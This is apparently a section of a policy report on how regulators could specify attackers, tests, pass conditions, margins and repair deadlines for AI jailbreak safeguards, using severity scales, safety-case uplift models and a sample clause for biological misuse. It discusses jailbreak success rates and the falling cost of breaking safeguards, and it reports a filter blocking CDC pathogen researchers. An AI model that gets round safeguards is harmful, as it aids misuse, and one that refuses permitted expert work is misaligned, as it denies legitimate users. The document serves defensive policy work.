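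CVSS gave companies and governments a common language, but people then used it to decide which flaws to fix first. Resilient Cyber explains that the score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. It cites research that found that choosing flaws by CVSS score alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has since stopped using CVSS to set repair deadlines for federal agencies and replaced it with a decision framework called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization. Another system, EPSS, estimates the chance that somebody will exploit a flaw within 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, organisations that use EPSS can cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work.

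Anthropic's draft partly avoids these faults, because ease and discoverability give some idea of how soon attackers will use a jailbreak. But it has no axis for what the jailbroken model can access. The same prompt might make a shop's chatbot say something embarrassing or make an AI agent connected to a bank's servers delete records. Resilient Cyber expects organisations will have to add this context themselves, and that most won't, as happened with CVSS.

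### Who does the grading

A developer that grades jailbreaks of its own model has an incentive to play down their severity, as AI Frontiers warns. When Anthropic called Amazon's finding minor, Anthropic's newest product was off the market and the company was reportedly considering a stock-market listing. Graders can only raise the level calculated from the four axes, but this doesn't prevent a developer from scoring the axes low to begin with.

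Outsiders can check the grades only if they can see the evidence. Anthropic's programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 is better than most in this respect. AI Frontiers reports that it requires no confidentiality agreement, and that researchers may tell other affected companies what they found and eventually publish it. Others can then dispute a grade, though publication doesn't give them the power to change it.

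Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent body to run the scale, such as OWASP, a software security nonprofit that already has a draft scoring system for AI flaws in general. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, so the recommendation isn't neutral, but the argument is sound, because software buyers would also distrust a severity scale owned by the companies selling the software.

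Since July, at least part of the work has moved to a wider group. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of the four axes in Anthropic's draft. An industry-wide scale would stop each company from inventing its own, but the companies would still be writing the scale used to grade their own failures.

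### A pass condition with several outcomes

A regulator could use capability gain and breadth from Anthropic's scale for the pass condition. Ease and discoverability fit less well, because they measure the attacker's effort, which the attack budget already limits. If a team finds a dangerous jailbreak within the budget, the safeguard shouldn't get a better result because the team had to work hard. Ease and discoverability are more useful for setting repair deadlines, since a developer has less time when a jailbreak is already public.

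For a list of 50 dangerous tasks, the condition might look like this, with invented figures:

| What a team within the budget obtains | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Only help that the developer had listed in its safety margin | No failure, but the developer reports it |
| Usable help with one to four tasks | The developer has 14 days to fix the safeguard and have it retested |
| Usable help with five or more tasks, by any number of techniques | The safeguard fails, and the developer restricts access until it passes |
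| Any single output that could cause severe harm by itself | The safeguard fails, whatever the number of tasks |

"Usable help" would mean help that the specified attacker couldn't get without a jailbreak from any tool on a published list. Graders independent of both the developer and its rivals would decide whether an output qualified. The rule would also need a limit on false positives.

With such a rule in place in June 2026, officials could have asked independent testers to try Amazon's technique on harder flaws. If it had found only flaws that Opus 4.8 could already find, Anthropic would have had to report it but could have kept Fable 5 on sale. If it had exposed abilities unique to Mythos, the government would have had published grounds for restricting the model.

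## Writing and revising a requirement for attacks nobody has seen

A regulator can specify the attacker, the test and the pass condition in a single requirement, but the figures in it will go out of date as attackers get better tools. The requirement therefore also needs expiry dates, conditions for retesting early and deadlines for repairs. Two documents from 2025 provide much of the structure, though neither is a law.

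### The UK principles

The UK AI Security Institute published its principles in February 2025, along with a template of questions for developers to answer. They set out five steps:

1. State the requirement, preferably with the threat actors and any assumptions.
2. List the safeguards. *System safeguards* stop people who have access to the model from getting harmful behaviour out of it. *Access safeguards* keep threat actors from using the model at all. *Maintenance safeguards* keep the others working over time.
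3. Collect evidence that the safeguards suffice, for example from expert attacks, fixed tests and automated attacks. Third parties should collect some of it or review what the developer has collected.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, write down why, and let outsiders criticise the reasoning. The institute also sees value in publishing it, with sensitive details removed if necessary.

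The steps include no figures for the attacker's budget, the margin or the time between reassessments, so a developer could follow all five while assuming a very weak attacker. The institute also can't make anyone follow them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that when a company refuses to let the institute test a model before release, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public.

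### From testers' hours to expected harm

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments that the developer has met them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. An adversary specification helps set the scope, because an argument about novice attackers may not hold for expert ones.

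Clymer and colleagues wrote a safety case for an imaginary developer's AI assistant. Its main claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds no more than a set amount of expected harm. The developer first has experts write a list of requests that represents one route to that harm. Testers then try to get the requests answered, and graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). Each tester's results give a curve of requests answered against hours spent on evasion, including time lost to account bans, and the developer combines these curves.

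The last step converts hours into harm, using what Clymer and colleagues call an *uplift model*. Let *a* be the number of attempts to cause the harm each year, *D* the damage if one succeeds, *f(t)* the distribution of the time people put into an attempt, and *p(t)* the chance of success after time *t*. The expected harm per year is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt.$$

Experts estimate *p* for someone with no AI assistant and for someone whose assistant has no safeguards. Safeguards then delay the second person. If they would need time *r/Q* to make *r* requests without safeguards, and evading the safeguards for those requests takes an extra *E(r)*, then

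$$p_{\text{safeguards}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{no safeguards}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

The attacker makes the same progress but later, and many attackers will have given up by then. The assistant's contribution is the expected harm with the assistant minus the expected harm if it didn't exist.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, twenty people a year attempt an attack that would kill 1,000 people. They spend an average of two months each on it, or 40 months in total. Their chance of success rises linearly with the time they spend. Evading the safeguards takes three extra hours for every hour of useful work, so progress is four times slower.

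| | Chance of success per month of effort | Expected deaths a year | Deaths added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.01% | 4 | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 0.1% | 40 | 36 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.025% | 10 | 6 |

A regulator could also use the model in reverse, by choosing a tolerable level of harm and calculating how much the safeguards must slow attackers down. If the limit is six added deaths a year, they must slow attackers by a factor of four. The number of attempts is hard to know, but it has a limited effect on the requirement in this example. Even with 200 attempts a year, the required factor would be about 8.7, and it could not exceed ten because at that point the assistant would be no help at all.

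The model's other assumptions matter more. It treats time as the only obstacle, and it assumes that nobody succeeds in under two weeks and that a better assistant doesn't lead more people to try. Clymer and colleagues call it a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and they consider this kind of safety case hard to justify where a few answers are enough to cause great harm. The model is more useful for deciding how strong a safeguard needs to be than for certifying that one is safe.

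The developer in their example keeps testing after release and has a month to respond once the estimated risk is heading for the limit. To check whether a month is short enough, they simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes every safeguard useless. With their example figures, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because attackers still had to do the rest of the work needed to cause harm. The month is arbitrary, and it would be far too long if a jailbreak let somebody cause the harm in days.

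The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this as one route among several and expects developers to adapt it. OpenAI's later *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, applies safety cases to the training of models rather than to misuse. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

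### A sample clause

The following clause covers biological misuse of a hosted model, which people can use only through the developer's servers. All the figures are invented.

| Field | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Protected outcome | The safeguards prevent usable help with a secret list of 50 tasks involved in making or spreading a biological weapon. Help is usable if the attacker couldn't get it without a jailbreak from any tool on a published list. |
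| Attackers | A *copier* has no relevant skills and $100, and can use any jailbreak that has been public for more than two days. A *finder* is a team of two professional jailbreakers, one with a biology degree, who have $5,000. |
| Access | Both can use every public interface, start new conversations at will, and open new accounts when the developer closes old ones. |
| Knowledge | The copier knows what is public. The finder also knows the design of every safeguard, but not the filter's training data. |
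| Freedom to adapt | The finder may use any method and any available AI tool, including downloaded models without refusals. |
| Attack budget | The budget covers labour at $100 an hour, tools, queries and replacement accounts. Attackers get as many tries as it will buy. |
| Margin | Testers who play the finder get $20,000, four times the expected budget. |
| Test | The developer runs a fixed suite before every release. Five teams that the regulator chooses carry out an adaptive test. After release, a bounty pays at least $80,000. |
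| Pass condition | The copier gets no usable help. No team of finders gets usable help with five or more tasks, or any single output that could cause severe harm by itself. The safeguards block no more than 1% of harmless biology questions. |
| Stronger attackers | The developer needn't stop them, but must watch for them and report any signs to the government. |

At $100 an hour, a jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours costs about $700 in labour, so the harder of the two systems the UK institute compared would fail easily. A budget of $20,000 would buy, for example, 150 hours of work and $5,000 of tools and queries. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case has up to $30,000, but that has to cover the attack itself.

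The fixed suite provides evidence about the copier and, if it includes harmless questions, measures false positives, but it can't show what a finder would achieve. The regulator needs the adaptive test to find that out. This test covers the finder's budget, knowledge and freedom to adapt, as well as the margin. Five failed attacks still leave a lot of uncertainty, since 45% of such teams might succeed.

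The bounty mainly provides evidence about the period after release, when new tools appear and more people attempt attacks. It can also show that the rule describes attackers wrongly. If someone with no experience of jailbreaking wins the prize over a weekend, the rule-writer was wrong to assume that finding a jailbreak takes two professionals. But none of the three methods can show whether real attackers have $5,000 or $500,000. The regulator has to learn that from police, intelligence agencies and past cases, and should publish as much of its reasoning as it safely can.

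The sample of harmless questions should include a separate set from professionals, with its own limit on false positives. Otherwise, a filter could block every virologist and still keep its overall false positive rate under 1% if most biology questions come from schoolchildren. The Next Web reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with information on pathogens during a hantavirus outbreak.

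### How long a margin lasts

Suppose that a safeguard only just passes, so that breaking it costs $20,000, and that the cost then halves every six months:

| Months since the test | Cost of a break | Multiple of the expected $5,000 budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20,000 | 4 |
| 6 | $10,000 | 2 |
| 12 | $5,000 | 1 |
| 18 | $2,500 | 0.5 |

The fourfold margin has gone after a year, although the developer has changed nothing. In general,

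$$\text{life of the margin} = \text{halving time} \times \log_2(\text{margin}).$$

A sixteenfold margin would last two years. If the cost halved every three months instead, the fourfold margin would last only six.

Six months is a guess. The UK AI Security Institute found that the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete on their own was doubling every few months, and that the doubling was getting faster. Finding jailbreaks is a different skill, but better AI tools should make it easier too. The fortyfold rise in expert effort that the institute reported isn't evidence against this, because it comes from comparing two different models. The easiest known attack on an unchanged safeguard will rarely get harder. An approval should therefore apply to one version of the model and its safeguards, and it should expire.

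If the regulator expects costs to halve every six months, it could make approvals last nine months. By then the cost of a break would have fallen to about $7,100, leaving three months to finish the next test before the margin runs out. The regulator would also have to update the figures in the clause, much as NIST sets retirement dates for ciphers and smart-card experts revise their scores. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who drafted that part of the EU's code proposed reviewing it regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. Two years might suit the general wording, but costs that halve every six months would fall sixteenfold in that time, so the budgets and margins should go in an annex that officials can revise more often.

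Frequent revision also makes it easier to weaken a rule quietly. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened the commitments in their safety frameworks without a clear justification. Whenever developers change their frameworks, the EU code requires them to add a version number, a date and an explanation. Regulators should publish the same details whenever they change their own figures.

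### Retesting and repairs

Some events should lead to action before the approval expires. Again, the figures are invented:

| Event | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| It changes the model, replaces or removes a filter, or adds a new way to use the model | Pass the adaptive test again before release |
| It makes a smaller update to a filter | Run the fixed suite |
| Somebody finds a break that costs between $5,000 and $20,000 | Repair the safeguard and have it retested within 30 days |
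| Somebody gets usable help with one to four tasks for less than $5,000 | Repair the safeguard and have it retested within 14 days |
| Somebody gets usable help with five or more tasks, or a single output that could cause severe harm, for less than $5,000 | Restrict access within two days, until a repaired version passes |
| A working jailbreak becomes public, whatever it cost to find | Block it within two days or restrict access |

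The rule on model changes has to cover minor versions. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), two kinds of automated attack succeeded in 2.7% of attempts against Claude Fable 5 and 8.2% against its successor, Fable 5.1. The study used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, a developer shouldn't assume a new version is at least as safe as the old one. For smaller updates, the EU code allows lighter tests at set points, such as after a certain time or a change in who can use the model.

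The margin's main purpose is to give the developer time to repair a safeguard without taking the model off the market. In the third row, a break costs $12,000, so the safeguard would no longer pass its original test, but the attackers in the clause still can't afford the break. The regulator could learn about falling costs from bounty reports and small adaptive tests every month or two. Clymer and colleagues would also have the developer buy jailbreaks on black markets if the price drops to what a novice might pay. One cheap break might be luck, so a regulator should check whether another team can find a comparable one at a similar cost before changing the figures for everyone.

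The deadline for fixing a jailbreak should depend on how quickly an attacker could use it to cause harm. The ease and discoverability scores on Anthropic's severity scale could help set that deadline.

The clause should also require the developer to look for attacks in its own records, because it can't repair a break it hasn't noticed. The regulator could test this by having a team attack the live service without warning and timing the developer's response. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers practise such responses before release.

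Incident reports would provide more evidence. Under the EU code, companies must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem. A jailbreak that a researcher finds before anyone has used it might not count as a serious incident, so the clause needs to separately require companies to report successful attacks.

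These duties give developers a reason not to look for breaks, since finding one could take their model off the market. As a partial remedy, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes reducing penalties for companies that find a violation through systematic audits, disclose it promptly and fix it. Certain serious or bad-faith cases wouldn't qualify. The reduction should cover fines but not the duty to restrict access, because a break is just as dangerous when the developer has been honest about it.

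### Models that nobody can recall

Repair deadlines are useless once a developer has published a model's weights, because the developer can't update the copies on other people's computers or see how people use them.

The relevant attackers also include people who will download the model years later. If the cost of a break halved every six months, it would fall about a thousandfold in five years. A safeguard that must withstand an attacker with $5,000 in five years would therefore have to withstand one with about $5 million today. Refusals that a user can train away could not plausibly meet that requirement.

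The clause for an open-weight model should therefore depend on what the model can do without its safeguards. Specialists would remove the refusals, train the model further on biology and connect it to the best available tools. They would then test whether it gives a novice usable help with any of the 50 tasks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls this kind of argument an *inability safety case*, because the model is safe only if it lacks the dangerous ability. The specialists can't test with tools that don't exist yet, so a model that almost gives usable help today should fail.

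Such a rule could block some valuable releases. Zhang notes that open weights give researchers broader access and spread power more widely. The danger of a release also depends on what people can already download. In August 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested it on troubleshooting in biology. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model. But leading Chinese open-weight models scored about the same as gpt-oss-120b, so withholding it would have kept less from attackers than its score suggests.

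Each open-weight release also affects how the rules apply to other models. Under the sample clause, help that anybody can get without a jailbreak doesn't count as usable. A dangerous open-weight release would therefore make it easier for hosted models to pass, even though the public would be in more danger. The regulator should consider that effect before the release, because it can't be undone afterwards.

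One compromise is for the developer to host the model for a year before publishing the weights. Testers and bounty hunters could learn what people can get out of it while the developer can still withdraw it. However, governments don't yet have a clear procedure for stopping a release if the results are alarming. Zhang reports that official bodies in Britain and the United States recognise restrictions on open release as one of the strongest safeguards, but that there is no clear mechanism for deciding when to use them.

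### Rules, broad duties and liability

Some people would rather not write such a detailed clause. The law could instead give developers a broad duty to take appropriate precautions and let a regulator or court judge afterwards whether they met it. Or it could make developers pay for any harm their models help to cause.

A broad duty covers dangers that the rule-writer didn't foresee. If a developer satisfies the sample clause but knows that criminals have found another way to use its model, a court can still hold it responsible. However, the court has to decide after a disaster whether the developer acted reasonably, and by then the successful attack will look obvious. The developer also can't know in advance how much testing is enough.

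Liability spares the government from having to guess the attacker's budget. The developer knows its own system best, and having to pay for harm gives it a reason to find the cheapest way of preventing that harm. This could work well for moderate and fairly common harms, such as fraud, but it works badly for harms too large for the developer to pay for. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping to cause $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year. A company worth $100 billion can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss is only $100 million a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $500 million a year would be well worth the money to society, but not to the company.

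Compulsory insurance would narrow that gap, though insurers might refuse to cover such a loss. Victims would also have to prove that the model's help made a difference, which could be nearly impossible if the attacker used a downloaded model and kept no records.

*Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes something between a broad duty and a detailed rule. It would require developers to show, before they build or deploy a high-risk system, that their activities keep risks below acceptable thresholds. This puts the burden of proof on the party with the most information. But a developer that writes the whole safety case can also choose which attackers it covers. A regulator could specify a few attackers that every safety case must cover and leave the developer to add any others that its model makes dangerous.

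Harms on the scale of a biological attack require a detailed minimum, because somebody has to be able to stop a release before people die. This minimum needn't replace the other two approaches. The EU already combines a broad legal duty with a detailed voluntary code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators presume companies that follow the code comply with the law. A pass under the sample clause could create a similar presumption, which a developer would lose if it knew about a cheap way to break its safeguards and did nothing. The developer should still be liable for harm, since it would otherwise have no financial reason to do more than the minimum.

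Rules should include numerical attack budgets even though the science is very uncertain, because regulators will learn more about the right figure from enforcing an imperfect one than from waiting. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, argues for starting with safeguards that people already agree on and strengthening the rules as capabilities grow. OpenAI has an interest in rules that it helps to shape, but the argument is right for attack budgets.

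### Small developers, secrets and paid testers

In the sample clause, the budgets for the five teams total $100,000 per adaptive test, not including the bounty, grading or calibrating the teams. A leading developer could easily afford this, but a start-up that releases four versions a year might not.

Most start-ups shouldn't have to pay. The test makes sense only for a model that would give usable help with the listed tasks without safeguards, and a developer could show cheaply that its model falls short of that. The EU instead presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than a set amount of computing. The chairs of the code assumed that the rules would apply to 5 to 15 companies but warned that hundreds of models might pass the limit within a few years.

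The EU code allows simplified compliance for smaller companies. That is reasonable for paperwork, but a small company's model can be just as dangerous as a large one's. Timm and colleagues point out that attackers who fail to get help from one model could look for another that helps them. If small developers were exempt from the adaptive test, attackers would know to try their models. It would be better for the government to subsidise small developers' tests, or for several developers to share a filter, as long as each tests it with its own model.

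The regulator could publish passes and failures at once, with the version, the date and the attack budget, and add the exact cost of a break after the repair deadline. Developers may object that publishing the results would help criminals, because an attacker who saw in the public register that one model cost $6,000 to break and another $60,000 would know which to choose. FAR.AI has already published figures of this kind, and an attacker can learn much the same by trying a few models, but there is little reason to advertise a weakness while the developer is fixing it. The task list, the successful prompts and the filter settings should stay secret, but an independent reviewer should see them so that secrecy doesn't hide a bad test.

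The hardest objection to answer is that testers will go easy on a company that pays them. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models from inside the company. The arrangement includes useful protections, with protocols for conflict-of-interest disclosure, cooling-off periods, dispute resolution and the publication of results. Close access should also help the assessors find problems that outsiders would miss. But a developer that chooses its own assessors can decide not to invite them back.

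OpenAI has also supported two California bills that concern this problem, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. A regulator can go further by assigning the testing teams itself and paying them from a common fund that developers pay fees into. Each team would get a fixed fee for its work and a bonus for every genuine break. The bonus would give testers a reason to exaggerate their findings, so graders whose pay didn't depend on the result would decide which breaks were genuine.
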